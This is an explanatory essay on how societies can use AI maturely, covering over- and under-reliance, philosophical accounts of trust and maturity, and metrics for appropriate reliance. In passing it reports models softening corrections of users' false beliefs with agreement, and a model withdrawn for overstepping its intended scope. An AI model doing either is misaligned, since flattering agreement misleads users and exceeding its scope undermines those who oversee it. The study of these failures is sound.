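# Maturity in how societies use AI: trusting machine outputs neither too much nor too little

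## Trust, reliance and why the question is asked of whole societies

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do work which usually takes human intelligence, such as translating a letter, reading a medical scan or writing a computer program. A machine output is anything such a system gives people to use, such as an answer, a recommendation, a forecast, a document, a piece of code or, increasingly, an action. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong or unsuitable when one could have done better, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right and would have improved the result. A society's maturity concerns both errors. It lies in the habits and institutions by which people use, check and limit AI, and only partly in each user's good judgement.

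OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September 2026, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That is roughly one in five internet users, whose number the United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates at 6.3 billion (ITU, 2026).

### Why machine outputs are hard to judge

Suppose a woman rents a flat in a country whose language she learned as an adult, and has to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. She writes the letter in her mother tongue, a chatbot translates it, and a neighbour tells her the translation is excellent. A month later she writes her next letter directly in the new language and asks the same chatbot whether the grammar is right. It replies that the letter reads well, so she posts it.

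Her reasoning doesn't hold for a chatbot, though it would for a person, because a human translator that good could certainly spot a wrong ending. *M-GATE* (2026), a set of tests of language models (the systems behind chatbots) in several languages, found that most models preserve meaning competently when they translate between languages with plenty of written material. Yet the same models did little better than chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and they accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected sound ones. This is probably partly because the text they learned from contains many of the same mistakes, which makes common errors look normal.

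Nothing in the reply would have warned her. When people talk, hesitation and vagueness are useful clues that a speaker doesn't know the subject well. A language model produces text by predicting patterns, without a built-in check against the facts, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators assessed chatbot answers over three rounds and recognised fewer of the errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Users also tend to overestimate the reliability of longer answers, even when these are less accurate.

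Users may also miss a correction when a model makes one. People often build a false belief into a question, and *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models which do correct the belief tend to mix the correction with agreement. The wording of the question also affects whether the user learns of the error. In the same study, models objected less when a false statement came with a request for information than when the user asked them to verify it, even if they could detect the error in the latter case. They also objected less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

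Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" competence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a system that is highly competent at some tasks and often wrong on others, where users can't tell at first which are which. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a question the system handles well into one it often gets wrong. How much a system helps therefore depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the tasks it does reliably. Gans cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

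A system that is accurate on average can still make large errors on some inputs, so a good average is less reassuring than it might seem. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes small networks trained on an artificial task whose structure was completely known. On ordinary inputs the networks were nearly perfect, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the threshold the researchers had set. On inputs constructed as a harder test, the same networks at worst misjudged the probability of an outcome by about a quarter. These were toy networks, and the result does not carry over directly to a chatbot. If anything, the chatbot is the worse case, because people rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large system, or whether the system carries them out.

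*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are badly wrong, because current models lack several abilities that underlie human performance, including common sense and the capacity to monitor their own thinking. A model does not make up for a weakness the way a student can by working harder at a subject after a bad mark. The paper concedes that a future release may fix any particular failure it describes.

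As that concession suggests, experience with a system also goes out of date. Denar.mk's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно* reports that OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol later that month. The company dropped a planned GPT-6.1 Astra because it too often went beyond its intended scope, whereas in tests Sol followed its instructions better than its predecessor. A new version can be better or worse than the last in ways that matter to users. The tenant who finally learns that her chatbot is a bad proofreader may have learned this about a model that has since been replaced.

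### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

When the tenant posts the letter, she relies on the chatbot. Reliance is acting on a machine output, whatever one feels about the system. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, in which relying on something to do a job means acting on the supposition that it will do it. In this sense, people can rely on a person, a natural process or an artefact, such as a seat belt or a heating system.

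Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be exposed to harm if the system, or those behind it, prove unreliable. This is close to the usual definition in psychology, which *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) gives as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. People can rely on a system without trusting it. The tenant may suspect that the letter is full of mistakes and post it anyway, because the flat is cold and she knows nobody who could check it.

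Trustworthiness is how far a system and those responsible for it deserve to be relied on for a given task. The task matters because the chatbot in the example deserves to be relied on as a translator but not as a proofreader. The definition includes the people responsible because capability alone does not make a system trustworthy. Everett and colleagues observe that a highly capable system can still be deceptive, and they cite autonomous weapons, which people strongly distrust, largely on moral grounds, even though such weapons could be more efficient than soldiers.

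Trustworthiness in this sense is a property of the system and its makers, and people may see it where it is absent or miss it where it is present. Engineers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot make people trust it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have. For example, revealing how a system works should help people judge it, but the evidence on whether this raises trust is mixed.

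People's stated trust in AI can also differ from their behaviour. Everett and colleagues report many cases of people who say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. Conversely, participants in one cross-cultural study said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore a weak guide to how people use its outputs, and most of the benefit or harm comes from that use. This is why formal measures of appropriate reliance, the skill of telling good outputs from bad and acting on the difference, start from behaviour.

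### The dispute over whether an AI can be trusted

Some philosophers hold that it is a mistake to talk of trusting an AI. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues set out the general form of the argument. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motivations, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy.

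Much of the argument depends on its opening premise, which draws heavily on the philosopher Annette Baier. In her 1986 account, to trust people is to rely on them while assuming that they mean well. On this view, a chatbot cannot be untrustworthy in the way a swindler is, and it cannot be trustworthy either. This conclusion is not a warning about AI, since people may still be right to rely on a chatbot.

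The opposing camp argues that AI systems can be trusted, because trusting something means estimating how likely it is to perform and weighing the downsides of depending on it. But people make the same estimate about a laptop battery, so this account may leave no difference between trust and mere reliance. In work on medical AI that Zanotti and colleagues discuss, Ferrario and colleagues try to separate the two by whether the user is still monitoring the system. A physician who begins to use a diagnostic system relies on it while still judging how well it works. This reliance becomes trust when the physician continues to rely on the system without gathering more information.

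*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") takes a similar middle position. It argues that some forms of trust require feelings or a moral standing that current AI lacks, but that another form is an unquestioning attitude, which people can take toward a machine. It adds that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is, and that trust should be combined with vigilance, a readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance in this sense rules out actively searching for such signs, because someone who keeps searching is still questioning the system.

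This is sensible advice for a single user, but it works only when there are signs of error. A navigation system that directs a driver into a lake gives an obvious sign, but the chatbot that approved the tenant's letter gave none. The experience of the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* suggests that such signs become harder to notice as systems become more fluent. Even a vigilant user therefore needs help from someone who actively looks for errors.

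Zanotti and colleagues would keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" but separate it from trust between persons, and use it to capture the ethically relevant choices in how people design and use a system. A sceptic could probably accept most of that. The companies that build and sell AI are made up of people with motives and obligations, so even on Baier's terms one can ask whether those companies deserve trust. The remaining dispute is over whether the word "trust" should extend to the machine, and the answer makes rather little practical difference.

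The sceptic's argument would in any case change few people's behaviour, since even a user who accepts it may go on responding to a chatbot as if somebody were there. People apply social rules to machines and see personalities in them. Everett and colleagues describe a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The reason appears to be that people judge one another's competence and character from slight cues, often automatically, and do the same with anything they treat as a social partner. Fluent conversation is a strong cue to treat a chatbot this way.

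### Why the question concerns societies

One person can learn little about a system's reliability by testing it before depending on it. Suppose a chatbot gets one question in fifty wrong on some subject, and that its errors fall at random. Someone who asks it fifty questions has a better than one-in-three chance of meeting no error at all (0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times is about 0.36). Users may also miss the errors they do meet, because people mostly consult a chatbot about things they do not know. The results apply only to one kind of question and one version of the system. Finding a system's weaknesses takes a great many questions with known answers, repeated at each release. It makes sense to do this work once per release and share the results, which is one reason for having institutions that check machine outputs for everyone.

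People also largely use the same chatbot. When ChatGPT still had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI put its monthly web visits and mobile sessions at six times those of the next largest AI app. Different human proofreaders tend to overlook different mistakes, so a second reader is useful. If the tenant's neighbour checks the letter with the same chatbot, the second opinion may largely repeat the first. A weakness that would once have harmed the clients of a single bad adviser can now affect a very large number of people in the same week, none of whom has any particular reason to notice.

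AI also affects people who never chose to use it. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) cites Microsoft figures showing that 18.8 percent of the world's population aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI tool (one that produces text, images or the like) in the second quarter of 2026. The other four-fifths can still receive a letter that a machine wrote, or depend on an official who consulted one, and being careful with AI themselves does not protect them from other people's carelessness. For some, an employer makes the choice. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, watch a user's connected email and calendar and act without waiting for a prompt, and that they are on by default in the company's workspaces for large organisations. When someone writes to a person with such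 an agent, a machine may read the message without the sender knowing.

The risks of trusting AI too much or too little differ between societies. Infobae reports that the share of people using AI was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 16.2 percent across the global South. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* had put the United States at 31.3 percent a quarter earlier. Where few people use AI, the larger loss may well be the help they forgo, while a mistake shared by many users is a greater danger in a country where about three in four adults use it.

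A society can manage its reliance on AI mainly through literacy, measurement and limits. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill people need to use AI, judge its outputs and take part in decisions about it. With it, the tenant would have known that an AI system that translates well may proofread poorly. Before anyone can teach such facts, someone has to discover them by measuring how well AI systems perform and how well people handle those systems. A limit is a rule or norm that keeps AI out of a task or allows it only under stated conditions. For example, OpenAI's agents can pay for purchases, but Mediasat notes that the user has to confirm every payment.

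## Four accounts of maturity

Writers on technology use "maturity" in at least four ways, and whether literacy, measurement and limits would make a society mature depends on which one is meant. For Immanuel Kant, maturity meant that people think for themselves. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls a society mature with respect to something when its members take that thing for granted. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares humanity to an adolescent about to gain more power than it can handle. Engineers and managers score organisations on their maturity. The same society can be mature under one of these accounts and immature under another.

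### Kant: thinking without a guardian

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant defines enlightenment as people's release from *Unmündigkeit*, which translators render as immaturity, minority or tutelage. The word is a German legal term for being under age, when a guardian decides on one's behalf. Kant defines it as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. Maturity is then the ability to do so, and presumably also the practice, since he complains about adults who have the ability but don't use it.

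Kant calls immaturity "self-incurred" when it comes from a lack of courage and resolve. Unlike a small child who needs direction, an adult who could judge but would rather not has only himself to blame. Kant attributes this reluctance to laziness and cowardice. He gives the example of someone who relies on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for decisions about diet, and who need not think as long as he can pay for these services.

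In Kant's essay, guardians are glad to do other people's thinking for them. They first make their charges docile and then warn them of the dangers of walking alone. Kant thinks the dangers are modest, because people who fall a few times learn to walk, but one fall is usually enough to frighten them off. This part of the essay is hard to reconcile with his description of immaturity as "self-incurred". If, as he writes, a person kept in this state really is incapable of using his reason for the time being because nobody has ever let him try, then the guardians share the blame.

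Kant thinks few people can free themselves alone, but a public can do it together if it is free to argue in print. He calls such argument the public use of reason, and contrasts it with the "private" use of reason in a job or official post, where people may have to obey. An officer must carry out an order, but he may publish his criticism of it afterwards. People can therefore follow many rules and still be mature in Kant's sense, so long as they remain free to dispute the rules in public.

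Much of the recent work that applies Kant to AI concerns education. In *Have Courage to Use your Own Mind, with or without AI*, Watanabe (2024) argues that any aid, including a book, can either support a student's understanding or replace it. Watanabe concludes that ChatGPT and tutoring systems that choose each student's material threaten students' maturity, while tools for finding and mapping research literature can help. The analysis is theoretical and draws on published literature.

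Sorting by type of tool is probably too coarse, because the same tool can have opposite effects on different users. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) imagine Agnes, a nine-year-old who writes with the writing assistant Grammarly and does very little of the thinking herself. Later, as a professional editor, she can use the same program and keep nearly all her autonomy. They argue that autonomy comes in degrees and includes trusting others for good reason, and that thinking for oneself doesn't require working everything out alone. They also warn that some users become dependent on the tool while still believing in their own competence.

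Other accounts do not treat immaturity as self-incurred. Scherer, Neesham and colleagues (2023), in *New Challenges to the Enlightenment*, use "organized immaturity" to mean that technological and social systems reduce people's capacity for the public use of reason. Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026), in *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, apply the idea to universities. They fear that scholars and students will go from creating knowledge to consuming the output of a few companies' language models. Their argument is political, and they admit that universities rarely lived up to the ideal it defends.

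The remedy depends on which diagnosis one accepts. Users need encouragement, and perhaps criticism, if their immaturity is self-incurred, but if systems produce it, someone has to change the systems. Scherer and colleagues propose both protecting people from interference and building conditions in which they can develop as citizens. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, also starts from Kant's definition. It connects freedom with responsibility and disputes that self-regulation will be enough.

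On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand AI agents had produced it in 88 hours, with 616,000 lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When Gamburd (2026) discussed the proof soon afterwards in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, nobody was known to have read all 166 pages. Gamburd argues that Enlightenment thinkers had seen mathematics as the evidence that knowledge could do without authority, because anyone with enough patience could follow Euclid's reasoning for themselves.

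Gamburd places the break at the point where no human understands why a theorem is true, rather than at the use of computers as such. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem needed a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations, but people had devised the strategy. A mathematician who accepts a computer-checked proof is not making a mistake, so immaturity in Kant's sense differs from over-reliance. People can be immature while relying only on correct outputs. It is less clear that Kant would call this immaturity self-incurred, because a lack of courage is not what keeps most people from reading 616,000 lines of code.

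### Floridi: what nobody needs to mention

In *The Green and the Blue*, Floridi (2020) describes a mature information society as one whose members take digital technology for granted. Under a general test he published in 2016, a society is mature with respect to some feature F if the presence of F is no longer informative but its absence is.

His example is tap water. A guest in a Paris hotel expects the water in the bathroom to be drinkable. The hotel does not advertise this and the guest does not ask. A notice that the water was unsafe would be news, whereas in a place where travellers ask before they brush their teeth, the news would be that it was safe. France was therefore a "water mature society" in 2015, when nearly 700 million people had no access to safe water.

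Floridi offered the test as an alternative to counting equipment. The Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the share of each member's broadband connections that run over optical fibre. At the end of 2014, Japan, South Korea and Sweden led the table. Turkey ranked well above the Netherlands and the United States. Finland, Germany and Ireland were near the bottom, although one would hardly call those three immature information societies. Fibre makes it easier for an information society to develop, but having a lot of it is neither necessary nor sufficient for maturity. Floridi makes the same objection to counting computers or adding up investment in technology. The objection would also apply to measuring the share of a population that uses AI, so heavy use in the United Arab Emirates would not show that the country is mature.

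The test does not require skill either. In a society that is mature with respect to cars, plenty of people cannot drive and do not know how an engine works, but they expect roads, petrol stations and traffic lights to be there. Children who grow up with touch screens have no special gift for them; they are just surprised when a screen does not respond.

The guest in Paris is right to expect drinkable water, but Floridi's formula does not require an expectation to be right. He seems aware of this difficulty, because he values education partly for making people notice what they take for granted and ask whether it is justified. Such questioning is sensible, but a society could pass his test without it.

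### Technological adolescence

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel choosing someone to meet an alien civilisation asks an astronomer what one question she would ask it. She would ask how the aliens survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. The essay appeared on 26 January 2026, and Kahn (2026) puts its length at 20,000 words.

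Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as other people, appearing in one country in about 2027. A security adviser would worry about what this country wanted and whether terrorists or a dictator might use it. Even if it was peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change might be destabilising. Amodei expects AI systems like this, possibly within a few years, and doubts that our social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield" such power.

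Maturity in this sense is relative to power, so a society becomes less mature if its machines become more capable while its laws and habits stay the same. This could not happen under Kant's definition. Amodei also describes a trap in which AI is so valuable that governments and companies find it very hard to restrain, even when they see the danger. He considers stopping its development unrealistic, and would rather deny advanced chips to autocracies so that democracies gain a few years to build it more carefully. Amodei heads a company that builds AI, so this conclusion suits his interests, though it could still be right.

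The comparison with growing up is limited because adolescents mostly grow up whether or not they try, and they live among adults who have already done it. Humanity has no such adults to learn from, so the astronomer asks aliens. Amodei says that the outcome will depend on our character and determination as a species, but this gives little help in recognizing a mature society, beyond the fact that it has survived.

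### Maturity as a score

The Capability Maturity Model is one of the original maturity models for organisations. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it to help the US Department of Defense judge the firms that wrote its software. The 1993 version has five levels. At the lowest, "initial", staff improvise, and a project succeeds if it happens to have good people. At the "repeatable" level, the organisation plans its projects and tracks their cost and schedule so that it can repeat what it did before. At the "defined" level, all projects follow a documented standard process. At the "managed" level, the organisation measures that process and the quality of its products, and uses the measurements to control both. At the "optimizing" level, it also uses them to keep improving.

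Each level above the first lists areas in which the organisation must have certain practices in place. Level two includes managing requirements and assuring quality, for example, and level three includes training and peer review. To reach a level, an organisation must satisfy every area at that level and at all the levels below. Assessors therefore score how the organisation works rather than the quality of any given program. The model's premise is that a well-run process tends to produce good software. This is plausible, but a firm can also produce the paperwork without changing much about how it works.

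Still, outsiders can check such a score, and an organisation can use it to work out what to do next. Neither is true of Kant's definition or Amodei's comparison. Similar scales now exist for organisations that use AI.

### A country that follows its AI doctor

Suppose all ten million adults in a country take their medical questions to the same AI system and do what it recommends without thinking about it. The advice is right 98% of the time, which may well be better than what many of them used to get. If each adult asks one question a month, the system still gives 200,000 wrong answers a month. Most go unnoticed, because people who recover late or not at all rarely know that other advice would have helped them more.

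This country passes Floridi's test of maturity for medical advice from AI. People there would learn nothing from being told that sound advice is available, and would be astonished to hear that it was not. The 200,000 errors do not change this result, because the test concerns what people expect. A stricter test could require that failures become known, as they do when a hotel puts up a notice about the water. The country would fail that test, but it is not the one Floridi proposed.

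By Kant's definition the country is immature. Its citizens let the system decide for them, as Kant's immature person lets a physician decide his diet, and they no longer even have to give it much attention. They need no medical training to ask how often the system is wrong, for which patients, and who has looked into it. A defender of the country could fairly say that being unable to read a scan is a lack of knowledge rather than cowardice, but that doesn't excuse the citizens from asking these questions. They have stopped asking because the answers have always seemed fine. Bracker and van Woudenberg's milder account leads to much the same verdict, because the citizens' trust may be well placed but they could not give a good reason for it.

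Outsourcing thought to AI can be a failing even when the AI's advice is accurate. *Thinking for Yourself*, by Lanzing, Nys and Smits, discusses this outsourcing in terms of duties to oneself, which someone can neglect without coming to any harm. Amodei raises a similar worry. Among the indirect effects of AI, he imagines a system that watches people constantly and tells them what to do and say, so that they lead a life that is good in some ways but without freedom or any pride of accomplishment.

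Amodei, however, would mainly ask who controls the country's system and whether anyone could stop it. If its maker changed the advice to favour a particular drug, or if a new version began to fail, a population that never thinks about the system would be slow to find out. The country has been given a great deal of power over its own health and has not yet had to show that it can handle it. An assessor using a maturity model would need to visit the health ministry before reaching a verdict. If the ministry has no procedures for choosing or monitoring the system, the country is at the bottom level, however healthy its people are. The country could score well if the ministry had the right procedures, even if patients still gave the system no thought.

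### If a public body tests the advice

Now suppose a public body tests every release of the system on cases with known answers, publishes the results and can withdraw a bad version. The patients behave exactly as before.

Floridi's verdict stays the same, since the country had already passed. But the guest in Paris doesn't need to think about the tap water because other people do, and they test it whether or not anyone complains. Unreflective trust is harmless in his example largely because of this work, which the formula leaves out. Floridi observes that people in a mature information society take part in politics intermittently, when something calls for their attention. A body that finds errors can alert them. Without one, people in the country with the AI doctor might go for years without learning that something needs their attention.

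On a strict reading, Kant would not change his mind, because the patients still follow directions and a body that vouches for the directions is one more guardian. The Navier–Stokes proof supports this reading. A proof checker is about as strict a test as anyone could want, yet Gamburd finds that its certificate brings enlightenment in neither sense. It gives no one insight into why the theorem is true, and it does not help a public to reason for itself. A test report on medical advice would be weaker still, since it gives the error rate over many cases but does not show whether the advice to a particular patient was right.

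Kant's remarks on the public use of reason allow a more generous reading. If the testing body publishes its methods along with its results, doctors, statisticians and suspicious patients can argue with it in print. The country as a whole is then using its understanding, even though most people on most days are not. Kant would insist that the argument stay open. He writes that a church may not bind its members to an unchangeable creed, because a contract that shut off further enlightenment would be void even if parliaments confirmed it. On this reading, a secret testing office could make the advice just as safe but would leave citizens as immature as before.

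The tests also help individual patients, but only those who have heard of them. A patient who knows that an independent body checks the system, and roughly what it found, has a good reason to follow the advice and can say what that reason is. By Bracker and van Woudenberg's standard, she is more autonomous than a neighbour who takes the same pill without such a reason.

Amodei would consider the power to withdraw a bad version more important than the tests, and he would expect the system's owners to resist any use of that power. The country's score on a maturity model would rise immediately, because the upper levels, unlike the lower ones, require measuring quality and acting on the measurements.

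### A working definition

The case suggests that the patient should not be expected to do all the reflecting, and that good advice does not make reflection unnecessary. The following proposed definition appears in none of the four accounts. A society uses AI maturely for a task to the extent that competent and accountable people check whether machine outputs should be relied on for that task, its habits and rules follow their findings, and anyone affected can learn of the findings and dispute them.

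On this definition, the country without a testing body is immature even though its AI doctor is good, because it has only been lucky. A country that has a testing body also falls short if the body keeps its results secret, because nobody can dispute them. The same is true if the body reports that the system is unreliable for, say, pregnant women, and they go on using it as before. Patients need to know that the system does not handle some questions well, and enough of them must be willing to complain when something seems wrong, but they do not have to examine every piece of advice. Institutions need people who complain, if only because testers who never receive complaints have little reason to re-examine their methods.

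Floridi's later work contains a precedent for placing part of the reflection in institutions. Floridi criticises picturing society as a structure of bricks, in which honest people add up to an honest society, and wants political thought to start from the relations between people. Careful users may likewise fail to add up to a careful society, because no single patient is likely to notice errors as rare as the AI doctor's.

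Kant would probably object that the definition excuses most people from thinking for themselves. He would say that a patient who could dispute the findings but never does is still under others' direction, even if her guardians are competent and publish their work. He also calls "statutes and formulas" the fetters of an everlasting tutelage, and a testing regime consists largely of these. The objection has force, but the best answer is that nobody has time to be mature in Kant's sense about everything, and someone may leave the testing of medicines to others so that she can think about something else. That answer is incomplete, because she may also do so to avoid thinking at all.

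Floridi could say that the definition repeats the mistake about fibre. Testing bodies and published reports help a society to mature, but counting them is a poor measure of what its members have come to expect. He might add that a traveller who still wonders who tests the water has not arrived in a water mature society. The definition does allow her to forget about the laboratory, as long as it keeps working and she can find it when she needs it. Grunwald raises a related difficulty by asking whose maturity Floridi's proposals refer to once relations replace individuals as the basic elements of politics. The same question applies here with some urgency, since calling a society immature is also a way of ranking it below others and offering to be its guardian.

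Amodei would object that checking outputs task by task works when a society has time to make mistakes and correct them, as it usually does with medical advice, but is much less useful against an error that happens only once, such as an engineered pandemic or a seizure of power. The definition also compares a society's checks with the tasks it gives to AI, so it could rate a country highly for its well-tested medical advice even if nobody oversaw its most powerful systems.

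An assessor used to maturity models would find the definition too vague to apply. It has no levels and no list of required practices, and the words "competent" and "answerable" leave so much to judgement that two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same health ministry.

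## What appropriate reliance is and how it is calculated

An assessor who finds "maturity" too vague to score can start with a single decision in which a person sees a machine output and accepts or rejects it. Reliance is appropriate when people tell good outputs from bad ones and act on the difference. The same person can accept a wrong output (over-reliance) and reject a right one (under-reliance), so using AI more or less will not fix both errors.

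### Four outcomes and two ratios

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a procedure from research on human advisers, in which the person decides, sees the advice, and decides again. Suppose a nurse on a telephone advice line judges whether each caller needs to see a doctor that day. She then sees an AI system's recommendation and makes her final decision, and the right answer later becomes clear.

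When a nurse's initial decision matches the AI's advice, her final decision doesn't show whether she relied on the AI, because she would probably have made it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases, which leaves four outcomes. If the nurse was wrong and the AI was right, she can switch to the right answer (correct AI reliance) or keep her own (under-reliance). If she was right and the AI was wrong, she can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or switch to the wrong one (over-reliance).

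Two ratios summarise these outcomes over many cases. Relative AI reliance is the number of correct switches divided by the number of cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance is the number of correct refusals to switch divided by the number of cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong. Someone who always follows the AI has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. Either ratio alone can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so reporting only one ratio would have made the examples look like a success or a failure.

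Some researchers include the cases of agreement. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten used the two ratios. About ten others used an older definition, under which a nurse who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong has over-relied. That seems unfair to her if she would have made the same mistake without the AI. But the advice may have stopped her from thinking again or asking a colleague, which the two ratios cannot measure. Because studies define over-reliance differently, their figures for it are often not comparable.

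### A thousand calls

Suppose the nurse takes 1,000 calls. Her relative AI reliance is 0.8 and her relative self-reliance is 0.4.

| Before the nurse sees the advice | Calls | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 |
| Only the AI right | 200 | 160 |
| Only the nurse right | 100 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

The nurse alone would have been right 700 times and the AI alone 800 times. Together they are also right 800 times, because she corrects the AI in 40 calls and wrongly overrules it in another 40. If she always knew when to follow it, they would be right 900 times. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so the nurse's reliance narrowly falls short. This is a demanding standard, since she gets 100 more calls right with the AI than without it, but a manager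 could fairly ask what her judgement adds when the AI alone would do equally well.

With the same ratios, the pair can do worse than the AI alone once the AI improves. Suppose the nurse alone would still be right in 700 calls, but a new version of the AI is right in 680 of those and in another 280 that she would get wrong. With ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, she now corrects the AI in 8 of the 20 calls where only she is right, and wrongly overrides it in 56 of the 280 where only the AI is right. The pair gets 680 + 224 + 8 = 912 calls right, whereas the AI alone would get 960. She judges advice no worse than before, but the AI now makes fewer errors for her to catch and gives more good advice for her to reject.

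The sum of the two ratios is also a simple test of whether someone can tell good advice from bad. If the nurse had followed the AI in a random 70% of disagreements, the relative AI reliance would be about 0.7 and the relative self-reliance about 0.3. Random choice makes the ratios add up to about 1 whatever the percentage, so only a sum above 1, such as the nurse's actual 1.2, is evidence of this ability.

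This test casts doubt on one conclusion Schemmer and colleagues drew from their data. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the advice came without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72, and the researchers took the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures add up to only 1.02. People who kept their first answer about 70% of the time, without looking at the advice, would have done nearly as well.

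### Judging a decision without hindsight

Both ratios depend on the outcome, which the nurse could not know when she decided. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance this way. It describes two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so relying on the advice was "appropriate" in only one case. In another example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of the answer, and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is surely sensible even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

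Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than they would, and not otherwise. That expectation depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only the AI's average record can do no better than always follow the AI or always follow their own judgment, whichever is more accurate. But an experienced photographer knows that a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works, can fail in snow, and overrides it there.

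This knowledge helps only if the errors have a pattern. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) give the example of a screening tool trained on data from a dengue fever outbreak, which may later diagnose dengue too often. A user who knows this can doubt a dengue diagnosis and accept the others. If the errors are random, nobody can pick them out, and the nurse in the example cannot get the 900 right answers however careful she is.

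Fok and Weld's definition is fairer for a single decision. Over many decisions luck mostly evens out, so the two ratios remain useful, provided that nobody expects them to reach 1. However, good ratios do not make up for a lack of competence. Fok and Weld describe two people who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them see exactly when it is right. Both rely on it perfectly. With the AI's help, one improves from 80% correct to 82%, and the other from 50% to 55%.

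### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A supervisor who sees the nurse's results might tell her to trust the AI a little less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to work out whether this would help. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. It then separates two losses, one from having the wrong reliance level and the other from following the AI in the wrong cases.

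The nurse and the AI disagree in 300 calls. She follows it in 220 of them, rightly in 160 and wrongly in 60, so her reliance level is 73%. A perfect judge would follow it in 200, or 67%, so she relies on it slightly too much. Someone who also had to follow the AI 220 times, but could choose the calls perfectly, would follow it in all 200 calls where it alone is right and in 20 where it is wrong, and would end with 600 + 200 + 80 = 880 right answers. The wrong reliance level therefore accounts for 20 of the 100 right answers that the nurse misses. The other 80 come from failing to tell when to follow the AI, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, and she would not recover them by simply trusting the AI less.

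Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

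The distinction also matters when an intervention appears to work. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points. But people became more willing to follow both right and wrong advice, and there was no evidence that they got better at telling them apart. Following advice more often raises the share of appropriate decisions whenever the advice is mostly good.

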